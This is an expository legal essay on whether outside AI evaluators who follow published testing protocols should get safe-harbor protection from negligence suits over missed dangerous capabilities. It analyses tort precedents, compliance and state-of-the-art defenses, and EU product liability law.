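# Safe Harbors for AI Evaluators Who Follow Published Testing Standards

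## Why an AI evaluator could be sued, and what a safe harbor would change

In law, a safe harbor is a rule that reduces or removes liability for people who meet stated conditions. One proposed safe harbor would cover AI evaluators, which are organizations outside the developer that test an AI model and report on its capabilities or risks (some laws call them auditors). It would give an evaluator some protection from lawsuits over findings that later proved wrong, provided the evaluator had followed a recognized protocol, meaning a published description of how to run, record and report a test. Whether this is a good idea depends largely on how such testing works, how it fails, and who could hold an evaluator liable for the failure.

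### Testing for a dangerous capability

In a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator checks whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a computer network. The evaluator gives the model tasks that stand in for the harmful act, scores its attempts and writes up the results. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a task at first may succeed after the evaluator rewords the prompt, provides the software a human intruder would use, trains the model further on similar tasks, or lets it try again.

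Just repeating a test can reverse its result. If a model succeeds in 2% of independent attempts at a task, a single attempt will usually miss the ability, but a hundred attempts will reveal it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

One success is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but a failure shows only that this evaluator, with these tools and this much time, did not bring the capability out. A report that a model lacks a capability is therefore always an inference from a limited search. The report is a miss if the model had the capability when the evaluator signed it. A miss is different from a report that was correct when signed but has gone out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

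Reputation is a weak check on careless evaluation because nobody may ever notice that an evaluator missed a dangerous ability. The miss comes to light only if someone later draws the ability out and reports it, and few people have reason to test a model once its developer has replaced it. A criminal who discovers the ability will keep quiet about it, and the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a legal study of the firms that audit and certify AI systems, warns that a gatekeeper's failure may be impossible to identify where certifications are opaque.

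In a hypothetical case, an evaluator spends 60 working days testing a model under a published protocol and reports that it lacks a dangerous cyber capability. The developer releases the model. Nine months later, better elicitation shows that the model had the capability all along, and a hospital harmed in an attack that used the model sues the evaluator.

### Who might sue

Someone who sues an evaluator for missing a problem would usually claim negligence, which is a failure to take the care a reasonable person or professional would take in the circumstances. The claimant has to show that the evaluator owed the claimant a duty of care, fell short of that care, and so caused the loss. Showing that the evaluator missed a problem is not enough, because the result alone does not establish how careful the evaluator was. A careful evaluator can miss a problem, and a correct result can be luck.

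The developer has the most direct route to suing the evaluator because the two have a contract. If the hospital won damages from the developer, the developer might try to recover them from the evaluator. Langenbucher thinks AI providers that hire outside gatekeepers may have such a right of recourse. The outcome would depend largely on the contract, which might well cap what the evaluator owes. Developers could also sue over a report that does find problems. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that contests good-faith findings after they cause a backlash against its products or a fall in its share price. A safe harbor that covers only missed problems would not protect the evaluator from that suit.

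People outside the contract who relied on the report could claim negligent misrepresentation. Many American courts take the rule from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. Under that rule, a supplier of information is liable only to a limited group that it meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide, and only for losses in the kind of transaction the information was meant to influence. The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) shows how narrow the rule is. The accounting firm Arthur Young had approved accounts in which Osborne Computer showed a small operating profit. The company went bankrupt within the year. An expert for the investors counted more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and put the true result at a loss of more than $3 million, and a jury awarded about $4.3 million for professional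 negligence. The court held that an auditor owes a general duty of care in conducting an audit only to its client. Other people can recover for negligent misstatements only if they relied on them in a transaction the auditor intended to influence.

A closer parallel to AI testing comes from data security. Merrick Bank required a card processor, CardSystems, to pass a security assessment before handling its transactions. The assessor, Savvis, reported full compliance in June 2004. Hackers then broke in and exposed as many as 40 million card numbers, and a forensic investigation found that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years. Merrick claimed $16 million in fraud losses, legal fees and penalties, according to the law-firm blog post *liability for data security auditors* (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2009). The judge in *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc.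 et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2010) let the claim proceed because the complaint placed Merrick in a small group of banks whose decisions Savvis had meant to influence. The same court had already dismissed negligence claims by an insurer of credit unions, which belonged to the much larger class of everyone in the card system. The 2010 ruling tested only the complaint and did not decide whether Savvis had been careless.

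A company that received the evaluator's report and adopted the model because of it might be in roughly the same position as Merrick. The hospital, which was attacked by a stranger, is in a different position because it did not rely on the report.

A hospital's better argument rests on section 324A of the same *Restatement*, which covers people who agree to perform a service for one party that they should recognize is necessary to protect another. If they fail to take reasonable care and physical harm results, they may be liable to the injured third party if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty their client owed the third party, or if the harm occurred because someone relied on their work. The hospital's lawyers would argue that the developer relied on the evaluator's report when it released the model, and that the release gave the attacker a tool for the attack.

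Courts have applied this reasoning to product testers. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a man who was helping to put out a fire. Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), a non-profit testing organization, had approved the design. The judge could find no earlier decision on a testing company's liability in Virginia, whose law applied, or seemingly anywhere else. The judge still declined to dismiss the case against UL before trial, but assumed UL's negligence only for the sake of argument.

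UL won in the California Court of Appeal's *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003). The family of a repairman who had died of an asbestos-related cancer sued over small appliances that UL had certified. The court held that UL had not undertaken to protect him from the medical risks of asbestos, because it had tested the appliances for fire, electric shock and sharp edges but never for those risks. The court contrasted this with an earlier case about a plumbing-standards body that kept a plastic pipe in its directory of approved products for eight months after tests had shown the pipe to be substandard. Builders bought the pipe while it was still listed, it deteriorated, and an appeal court revived the claim against the standards body. An AI evaluator that learns it missed a problem and doesn't correct or withdraw its report could face a similar argument.

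In the invented case, the evaluator could not defend itself by pointing to the scope of its work, because it had agreed to test for cyber capability. The hospital could still have trouble recovering its losses. Section 324A covers physical harm to people or their property, and a hospital's losses in a cyberattack may be mostly financial, such as lost income, a ransom, and the cost of restoring its systems. A patient whose treatment the attack interrupted might have a stronger claim. Causation is even harder to prove, because the claimant would need to show that a reasonably careful test would have found the capability, that the developer would then have withheld the model or guarded it better, and that the attacker could not have done the same damage with another model.

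European law is no more predictable. Langenbucher describes how TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, assessed the quality system of a French breast implant maker that was using industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine individual devices, and it left civil liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct under the same directive.

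None of these defendants had tested an AI model, so any prediction of how a court would treat an evaluator relies on analogy. The largest unknown is the standard of care. Arthur Young's critics could measure its audit against the accounting profession's published standards; one guide to them ran to more than 1,000 pages. AI evaluators have no standards that settled, and *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) lists the lack of universally accepted auditing standards as one of the field's weaknesses. Without an agreed standard, a jury in the hospital's case would hear experts disagree about how much elicitation was enough, after better elicitation had already revealed what the evaluator missed.

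Even a weak legal claim can change what work evaluators will accept. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors typically have far less capital than developers or insurers, and that their potential liability may be far greater than their fees. Auditors may reasonably turn down work on the highest-risk systems, where independent testing is most valuable.

### Three protections with one name

The safe harbor would protect an evaluator that had followed a recognized protocol. This protection could range from a modest advantage in court to complete immunity. Under the strongest version, the judge in the hospital's case would look at whether the evaluator had carried out the 60 days of testing as the protocol required, and would no longer need to decide whether a reasonable evaluator would have gone further. The hospital could still sue the developer, as well as the attackers if they could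 be found.

That remaining claim matters because some proposals would protect developers too. They would protect a developer from suits over harm its systems cause if it submits its systems or practices to an outside audit or certification. Brundage and colleagues think the case for this protection is strongest where users knowingly misuse a model in ways that even best practice could not plausibly prevent, and they warn against giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. If the developer and the evaluator were both immune, the hospital could sue only the attackers. For evaluators, the same paper recommends safe harbors that depend on compliance with established best practices and avoid this gap in liability.

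An older proposal would protect independent researchers from the developers whose models they test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven AI companies as they stood in early 2024. They found that terms of service generally prohibited the probing that safety research requires, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, researchers doing public-interest work had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Some companies promised not to sue security researchers, but those promises mostly covered traditional security flaws, and Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith.

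Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue anyone doing good-faith research under the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, through either independent review of access requests or a transparent appeals process. Neither would bind anyone outside the company, such as a hospital, or protect against criminal charges. The problem has outlasted those early policies. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks researchers face.

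Brundage and colleagues partly mix these proposals. They justify safe harbors by the size of auditors' potential liability, but several of the conditions they list, such as disclosed rules of engagement and protection from account suspension, come from the debate about researchers. A researcher's safe harbor protects someone who has found a flaw and wants to report it, while an evaluator's can protect someone who looked for a danger and missed it. A company can protect the researcher with a promise on its website, but taking away a hospital's right to sue the evaluator would ordinarily need legislation.

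### Diligence or frozen methods

Supporters of a safe harbor for evaluators argue that it would encourage diligence. Without one, an evaluator cannot know in advance how much testing a court will call reasonable. It can protect itself by refusing risky work, or by defining its task so narrowly that, like UL with asbestos, it never undertook to look for the harm that occurred. A safe harbor would give it a reason to do everything the protocol requires and to keep records that prove it. A demanding protocol would then lead careless evaluators to meet its standard, and more organizations could accept the legal risk of evaluating the most dangerous models.

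Opponents reply that evaluators would do only what the protocol required. In the hospital's case, the protection would be complete on day 60. Spending another day on a new elicitation method would cost money without strengthening the legal defense, and replacing a prescribed step with a better one might even weaken it. As methods improved, the protocol's test would become weaker by comparison but still give full protection. Langenbucher sees a milder form of this danger in a proposal to make AI gatekeepers publish their methods, which could lock in standards of review too early, but accepts the risk for the sake of transparency. A safe harbor would go further than publication because it would give evaluators legal protection for following the published method.

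## Compliance defenses: how much protection following a standard gives

How far a safe harbor would change an evaluator's behavior depends on how much following the protocol protects the evaluator in court. From strongest to weakest, the protection can be immunity, an affirmative defense, a rebuttable presumption, or evidence that a court may weigh. The hospital's lawsuit over the missed cyber capability would go differently under each.

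### Four degrees of protection

Immunity, which Michigan gave the makers of federally approved drugs for decades, bars the claim entirely. If the evaluator shows that it carried out the protocol, the law covers it and the judge dismisses the case, often before the hospital has seen the evaluator's internal records. Even if the hospital can prove carelessness, it loses unless it shows that the evaluator left out part of the protocol or that an exception applies, typically one for fraud or intentional wrongdoing.

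An affirmative defense also defeats a claim of carelessness, but the evaluator has to raise it and prove it, if necessary at trial. If the test logs for three of the 60 days are missing, the gap hurts the evaluator, because the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A hospital that can't fault the protocol may therefore still win by attacking the records. But once the evaluator has proved compliance, it doesn't matter whether the jury thinks the evaluator should have done more. In practice, the defense can protect almost as much as immunity does. When California's SB 813 offered an affirmative defense to anyone sued over a certified AI system, the California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), described the effect as near total immunity.

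Under a rebuttable presumption, if the evaluator proves that it followed the protocol, the court must treat the evaluator as having taken due care unless the hospital brings enough evidence to the contrary. The strength of the protection depends on what evidence the hospital needs. If any credible evidence is enough, one expert's testimony that a competent evaluator would have trained the model further might end the presumption. The same testimony may have no effect if the hospital has to prove that the protocol itself was inadequate.

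Where compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, the hospital has to prove negligence as in any other case, and the jury weighs the 60 days of prescribed testing with the other evidence. The hospital wins on this point if it persuades the jury that a reasonable evaluator would have done more, for instance because the protocol left out an inexpensive elicitation method that was already well known at the time of testing.

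### Why compliance is usually only evidence

American courts normally treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care. Under section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant who obeyed a statute or regulation may still be negligent if a reasonable person "would take additional precautions". Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, traces the rule to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), in which a railroad had taken the precautions a statute required at a crossing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that neither a legislature nor railroad commissioners could settle in advance what ordinary care would require in every later case.

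The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) applies the same approach to products. Under section 4, a product that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. A product that complies may still be defective, although the court should take its compliance into account. The usual explanation is that most safety regulations set only a minimum.

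Critics have long complained that this is lopsided, because a defendant can lose a case by breaking the rule but can't win one by obeying it. Geistfeld defends the difference by comparing costs and benefits. Reasonable care requires a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the expected harm it prevents, PL (the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss). A regulator who considers only one risk will require precautions for which B < PL₁. The duty of care extends to other foreseeable risks, so a court may need to ask whether B < PL₁ + PL₂. This broader test requires some precautions that the regulator's test does not.

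Suppose a protocol's writers considered only data theft, and another week of elicitation would cost $100,000 and prevent $60,000 in expected theft losses. They would sensibly leave it out. But if the extra week would also prevent $90,000 in expected harm to hospital patients, its total benefit would be $150,000, and a reasonable evaluator would do the work. An evaluator that skipped a required step can't use the protocol's narrow focus as a defense, because a step worth taking to prevent theft alone is also worth taking to prevent both theft and injury.

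Geistfeld would make compliance a complete defense when the rule-makers have already weighed all the risks in the case. A comment to section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* allows a court to hold that a compliant product is not defective if the standard is recent, addresses the specific design or warning issue in dispute, and came from a full, fair and thorough process that reflected substantial expertise. If someone misled the agency or withheld information it needed, compliance deserves little or no weight.

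A testing protocol might satisfy the expertise condition but have trouble with the recency condition. A more basic problem could be that a private body wrote the protocol, since both *Restatement* sections concern rules made by legislatures and government agencies. Judges owe private standards less deference and have been willing to call a whole industry's practice careless since at least *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

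### A stronger presumption in Texas

Texas protects some defendants who follow a standard but not others. Under section 1954.258 of the Texas Occupations Code (2019), meeting the state's minimum standards for asbestos work is no defense to a claim for damages. Under section 82.008 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code (2003), however, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that its design complied with a mandatory federal safety standard that applied when it made the product and governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm. The injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's judgment of the standard. The section's text on FindLaw includes a parallel presumption for products that went through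 federal licensing or approval before sale.

In 2024 the Texas Supreme Court decided how much evidence it takes to rebut the presumption. Sarah Milburn was riding in the middle of the third row of a Honda Odyssey. The seat belt there hung from the ceiling and had a lower anchor that detached so the seat could fold into the floor. The anchor was detached when she buckled up, so the belt crossed her chest but not her lap. A collision left her quadriplegic. Her lawyers asked 53 people to fasten an unanchored belt in the same model, and 50 did it wrong. The federal standard expressly permitted the design. A jury found that Honda had been negligent and that the standard was inadequate, and the trial court awarded her just under $26 million.

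The court reversed by seven votes to two, and Milburn recovered nothing from Honda. Justice Lehrmann, in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* (2024), reasoned that proof of a dangerous design could not by itself rebut the presumption, because Milburn had to prove that anyway and the presumption would then have no effect. She needed evidence about the standard itself, for example that the federal regulator had never considered that people might misuse detachable belts, or had looked only at cost. But the regulator had weighed the risk of misuse when it approved the design in 2004. One of Milburn's two experts had not read the standards, and the other only disagreed with the regulator's conclusion.

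Justice Devine dissented in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, objecting that the majority had made a rebuttable presumption conclusive in practice. He argued that the legislature had left juries to decide whether the standard protected the public. He pointed to Utah, where the evidence that proves a product unreasonably dangerous also rebuts the presumption. The Utah Supreme Court still saw some value in the presumption as an instruction to the jury to take compliance seriously. Under Kansas's version, Lehrmann notes, the claimant must prove that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions.

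If a state extended the Texas rule to evaluators, the hospital would need a witness who could explain how the protocol's writers chose their requirements and what they overlooked. An expert who said only that 60 days was too short would fall short, as Milburn's experts did. Under a rule like Utah's or Kansas's, that testimony could be enough.

The Texas presumption has two weak points that matter for AI testing. First, the standard must govern the particular risk. In *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to apply the presumption to an airbag that failed to deploy, because the federal standard tested how well airbags protected people in a crash, not how reliably they deployed. Similarly, a protocol that specified how to score a model's attempts but left elicitation to the evaluator might not protect an evaluator who missed a capability because of poor elicitation. Second,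 the standard may be out of date. Lehrmann left open the possibility that a material change in technology, or a run of new studies, could show that a standard was no longer adequate when the manufacturer made the product. For an evaluator, the relevant date would presumably be that of the test. A method that researchers discovered nine months later would not count against the protocol, but one already in wide use might.

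### When federal law blocks the claim

Federal law can give a defendant something close to immunity by displacing state law, which lawyers call preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a 1976 federal law on medical devices barred certain state claims against the manufacturer of a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved before sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists negligent design, testing and inspection of the device among those claims. The clause bars a state claim only if the claim would impose requirements different from the federal ones or additional to them.

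A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the same court let a claim over an FDA-approved drug go ahead. Diana Levine had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and argued that the label should have carried a stronger warning. Congress had written no comparable preemption clause for prescription drugs. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both state law and the FDA, but the court found that federal rules allowed a manufacturer to strengthen a warning without waiting for the agency's permission.

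So approval by the same agency blocked one kind of claim and not another, in large part because of what Congress had written. Car makers are in a position similar to Wyeth's. As Devine points out, the federal statute describes car-safety standards as minimums and states that compliance does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. Honda won because of a Texas statute. An evaluator relying on a federal protocol without an express preemption clause would have the same problem as Wyeth, since it could nearly always do more testing than the protocol required without breaking any rule.

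### Auditors who followed their profession's standards

Courts have also had to decide how much compliance protects professionals who check other people's work. In 1962 the accounting firm Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery was auditing Continental Vending Machine Corporation, whose president, Harold Roth, had been borrowing the company's money through an affiliate called Valley to finance his stock-market dealings. By the end of the financial year Valley owed Continental about $3.5 million, which it could not repay because Roth could not repay Valley.

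The auditors learned this before they certified the accounts. About 80% of the securities they accepted as collateral were Continental's own stock and convertible debentures. The footnote they approved referred only to "certain marketable securities" and did not mention Roth's borrowing. They valued the collateral at $2,978,000 on February 15, 1963. Ten days later it was worth $395,000, and Continental soon went bankrupt.

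In *United States of America v. Carl J. Simon* (Judge Friendly, 1969), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the convictions of three auditors for knowingly certifying a misleading financial statement. Eight leading accountants had testified for the defense that, apart from an error in the arithmetic of the debt, the statement's footnote was consistent with generally accepted accounting principles and auditing standards. The defendants wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if they had willfully departed from those standards. The judge instead told the jury that compliance could be "very persuasive but not necessarily conclusive" evidence of good faith.

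Friendly reasoned that accounting principles tell an accountant what to do in the usual case, where there is no reason to doubt that the company is run honestly. An accountant who does have reason to doubt it must extend the audit procedures to check. Suppose, similarly, that an AI model completes most of a network intrusion and then stops for no apparent reason, and the protocol requires no follow-up. The evaluator records that the model failed, as instructed, and signs the report. If compliance with the protocol is only evidence in the evaluator's favor, the jury could still hold the lack of follow-up against it. A broadly drafted immunity would protect the evaluator, unless the statute made an exception for problems the evaluator knew about or suspected.

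The comparison is limited because *Simon* was a criminal case about deliberate deception, and carelessness was not at issue. Friendly also stressed that the expert accountants had relied on the auditor's duty to make an honest judgment rather than on specific rules. A protocol with precise instructions for the situation that arose might carry more weight.

### Arguments over stronger defenses

The main argument for a stronger defense is that the people who write standards know more than juries. The American Law Institute, the body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes the *Restatements*, sponsored a 1991 study that Geistfeld says largely framed the modern debate. The study argued that regulators have specialized knowledge and can look at a risk as a whole, while a jury sees one injured person. It also warned that liability could discourage socially valuable activities and recommended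 wider use of the compliance defense. The Texas court also cited predictability, because its reading of section 82.008 lets manufacturers rely on federal standards when they design products.

Predictability may matter more for evaluators than for car makers, because evaluators can refuse risky work. A rule that leaves everything to the jury does little to help an evaluator price a job. Evidence of compliance protects the evaluator only after it has paid for a defense, perhaps through a full trial.

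The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that no certification process can anticipate every risk of a complex AI system, and that a developer with immunity would have little economic reason to do more than certification required. It also expected certifiers competing for business to lower their standards, since the worst penalty they faced under the bill was losing their official designation. Injured people would have to bear losses they were not responsible for. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the bill, told the committee that a special defense was unnecessary because courts can already weigh a standard on its merits and disregard it if it is bad.

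Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, also advise legislatures to be careful about letting compliance shield AI developers. A court can decide after a harm what adequate care meant in that case, so nobody has to update a rule beforehand. Industry may also find it harder to influence courts across many states than a single agency. But Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then. Court rulings may therefore come too late to guide evaluators whose methods change every few months, despite the flexibility that opponents of strong defenses value.

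Much of this disagreement is about the quality of the standard. A strong defense makes sense if the standard's writers considered the risk that later caused harm, had no stake in making the test easy, and revised the standard when they learned something new. Otherwise, a strong defense leaves the people harmed to bear the loss. A rule that treats compliance as evidence lets a jury distinguish good standards from bad ones, but the evaluator learns the jury's view only after it has done the work.

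### When the defendant is a tester

Most of these rules were developed for companies that make products. Section 82.008 protects product manufacturers and sellers, and section 4 concerns a product's design, instructions and warnings. An evaluator sells an opinion about someone else's product. If the hospital sued the evaluator today, the evaluator could probably use its compliance only as evidence that it had not been negligent.

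Compliance is also harder to prove for a test than for a product. Lehrmann thought it would usually be easy to tell whether a product met a safety standard, and nobody disputed that the Odyssey's seat belt did. A testing protocol governs weeks of work, and some of its instructions may call for judgment, such as to keep prompting the model until further effort seems unlikely to help. The hospital would deny that the evaluator had prompted the model enough, and the parties would be having the argument that a safe harbor is supposed to spare them.

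A presumption is particularly hard to draft for an evaluator. In Milburn's case, the court could separate the safety of the belt from the adequacy of the federal standard. But a hospital that claims the evaluator tested too little is usually also claiming that the protocol required too little. If the hospital can rebut the presumption by proving that a careful evaluator would have done more, the evaluator gains almost nothing. Requiring the hospital to show that the protocol's writers erred in their deliberations would give the evaluator near immunity.

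The concern about uncompensated victims, on the other hand, is weaker when a law shields only the evaluator, because the hospital can still sue the developer, which probably has far more money. Even then, the developer could tell the jury that it had commissioned an independent test, and offer the clean report as evidence of its own care. The hospital could not sue the evaluator over that report, because the evaluator had relied on the protocol.

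## The state-of-the-art defense

Under a compliance defense, a court compares an evaluator's work with a protocol written before the test began. An evaluator raising a state-of-the-art defense argues instead that nobody could have discovered or avoided the danger given what people knew at the time. The term "state of the art" causes confusion because lawyers use it to mean what a trade customarily does, the best that was feasible, or the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere. An evaluator that missed a capability might have a strong defense if the court looked at custom but a weak one if it looked at knowledge.

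### Custom, feasibility and knowledge

Industry custom is the easiest standard for a defendant to meet, but American courts do not treat meeting it as conclusive proof of reasonable care. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank the last barge of each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because their masters had received the morning's radio forecast. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, and the masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had only their own, which were not working. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the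 adoption of new and available devices".

Custom can also count against a defendant. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when a bathtub door made of ordinary glass shattered. Since at least 1965, New York landlords who had to install such doors had customarily used safety glass or plastic. The state's highest court ordered a new trial because the jury should not have seen certain statutes, but it thought a jury could find that an old door, once reasonably safe, had become unsafe as landlords turned to cheap safety glass. An elicitation method could likewise become part of ordinary care before any protocol mentioned it.

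The Texas Supreme Court separated feasibility from custom in a case about a fishing boat. In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's boat hit a submerged stump and threw him into the water with the motor still running, and the propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver falls out. Racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years. An inventor, George Horton, had applied for a patent on a simple one in January 1973, but he kept the idea to himself until he obtained the patent in 1974. Witnesses for Boatland, the retailer, testified that nobody could buy a kill switch in March 1973, when it sold the boat.

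McGee (1980), in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey*, defined the state of the art as the "technological environment" when the product was made, which includes scientific knowledge, economic feasibility and the practicalities of applying an idea. On this definition, an invention may exist but not be feasible because it costs too much or nobody has had time to apply it. The jury could therefore hear Boatland's evidence, and its verdict for the retailer stood. One justice objected that a manufacturer could easily and cheaply have built in a cut-off switch, and that the lack of such switches on the market merely reflected the industry's practice. On that view, the majority had treated industry custom as the state of the art.

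New Jersey's highest court considered whether a seller's ignorance of a danger is a defense in two cases about strict liability, which makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes without proof of carelessness. Asbestos manufacturers argued that the American medical profession had not recognized the danger of asbestos insulation until the 1960s. Writing for a unanimous court in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp*, Pashman (1982) assumed this was true but still refused to allow the defense. Strict liability concerns the safety of the product, so it did not matter whether the manufacturers were to blame for their ignorance. Pashman added that the state of the art is "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research". If the defense were allowed, a manufacturer could escape liability because it and its competitors had spent too little on that research.

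Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, the court confined the asbestos ruling to its own circumstances. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor and pharmacist, said he had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963. Her teeth came in gray, and she sued the manufacturer for failing to warn doctors. Schreiber (1984) reasoned that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". A manufacturer had to warn of dangers that it knew about, or should have known about from information that was reasonably available or obtainable. The law would treat it as an expert in its field, so it had to keep up with research and pay attention to complaints from doctors and patients.

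### The European defense

In European product liability law, the state-of-the-art defense depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge. Under Directive 85/374, adopted in 1985, an injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was at fault. Article 7(e) let the producer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge that existed when the producer first supplied the product.

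The British statute that put this into national law asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could win by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) requires the producer to prove that the most advanced knowledge in existence was not enough to discover the defect, regardless of its industry's practices. The producer's actual knowledge is irrelevant, because the law presumes that it was informed, but knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation.

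The court dismissed the Commission's case, partly because the Commission could not cite a British ruling that had misread the directive. The court left national courts to decide what "accessible" means. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, had suggested that a European producer might not be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

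Another difficulty arose in the English case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), which concerned people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton ruled that the defense was no longer available once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag.

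Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 law for products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product. Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defense and its objective test. The test also covers knowledge that emerges while the product is still within the manufacturer's control, which for software may include the period when the manufacturer can supply updates. Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that make producers liable for undiscoverable defects, or introduce such rules for specific categories of product if a public interest justifies them and they are proportionate. An AI developer could therefore have the defense in one EU country but not in another.

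### A version for evaluators

These rules protect companies that make or sell products. An evaluator does neither, so the rules would apply to it only by analogy. Schreiber notes that New Jersey courts had not imposed strict liability on doctors and dentists, whose patients pay for professional skill and must prove a lack of care. A court would probably treat an evaluator's report as a professional service too.

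In a negligence case, an evaluator would gain little from a separate state-of-the-art defense. If no accessible method would have revealed the capability, even a careful evaluator would have missed it, and the hospital cannot show that carelessness caused its loss. The defense would matter much more if a legislature made evaluators liable for every miss, careless or not. A version modeled on Article 7(e) would require the evaluator to prove that no elicitation method accessible on the test date would have revealed the capability.

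Suppose that training the model further on records of its own partly successful attacks exposed the capability nine months later. Two academics had described this method in a conference paper before the test, but no evaluator was using it. It would have added 15 working days to the 60, and the evaluator would have needed the developer's permission to retrain the model.

If the court looks at custom, the evaluator has good evidence, because none of its competitors would have found the capability either. The hospital can reply, as the cargo owners did in 1932, that the whole trade was behind. If the court looks at feasibility, the jury has to decide whether spending 15 more days was reasonable, whether the developer would have agreed to the retraining, and whether software for the method already existed or the evaluator would have had to write its own. If the court looks at the most advanced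 accessible knowledge, the evaluator loses because the paper was available, even though no evaluator had acted on it.

The result also depends on how far the method had spread by the test date:

| Who knew of the method | Custom | Feasibility | Most advanced accessible knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most evaluators used it | Evidence against the evaluator | Defense probably fails | Defense fails |
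| Academics had published it, but no evaluator used it | Evidence for the evaluator | Depends on cost, time and access to the model | Defense fails |
| One laboratory used it in secret | Evidence for the evaluator | Defense probably succeeds | Depends on the meaning of "accessible" |
| Nobody had thought of it | Evidence for the evaluator | Defense succeeds unless evaluators could readily have developed it | Defense probably succeeds |

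Repeated attempts create a problem for the strictest version of the defense, which requires an evaluator to prove that no accessible method would have revealed the capability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. A hundred attempts would have only about a 5% chance of revealing the ability, but 10,000 attempts would have about a 99% chance. Every evaluator knows how to run the same test again, so one that stopped after a hundred attempts could hardly meet that requirement. The rule would need to limit the search to what a reasonable budget allowed, and courts would then have to judge feasibility as well as knowledge.

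Burton's reasoning about infected blood could weaken the defense more. The hospital would argue that everyone in the field knows models can have abilities that tests fail to bring out, so the evaluator signed its report despite a known risk. If a court accepted this, the defense would almost never succeed. The evaluator could answer that the blood suppliers knew of a particular virus, whereas an evaluator can't infer anything about a particular model from knowing that tests are fallible. That answer is less convincing if the evaluator had agreed to look for the specific capability it missed.

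### Unpublished methods

Some of the best elicitation methods may never be published, because a developer or an evaluator keeps them to itself. The closest precedent is Horton's kill switch, which existed when Boatland sold the boat. The jury was free to give its existence little weight because no boat dealer could have bought one. The European requirement of accessibility supports similar treatment of unpublished methods, since a method known only to a rival laboratory's staff is harder to obtain than an article in an obscure foreign-language journal.

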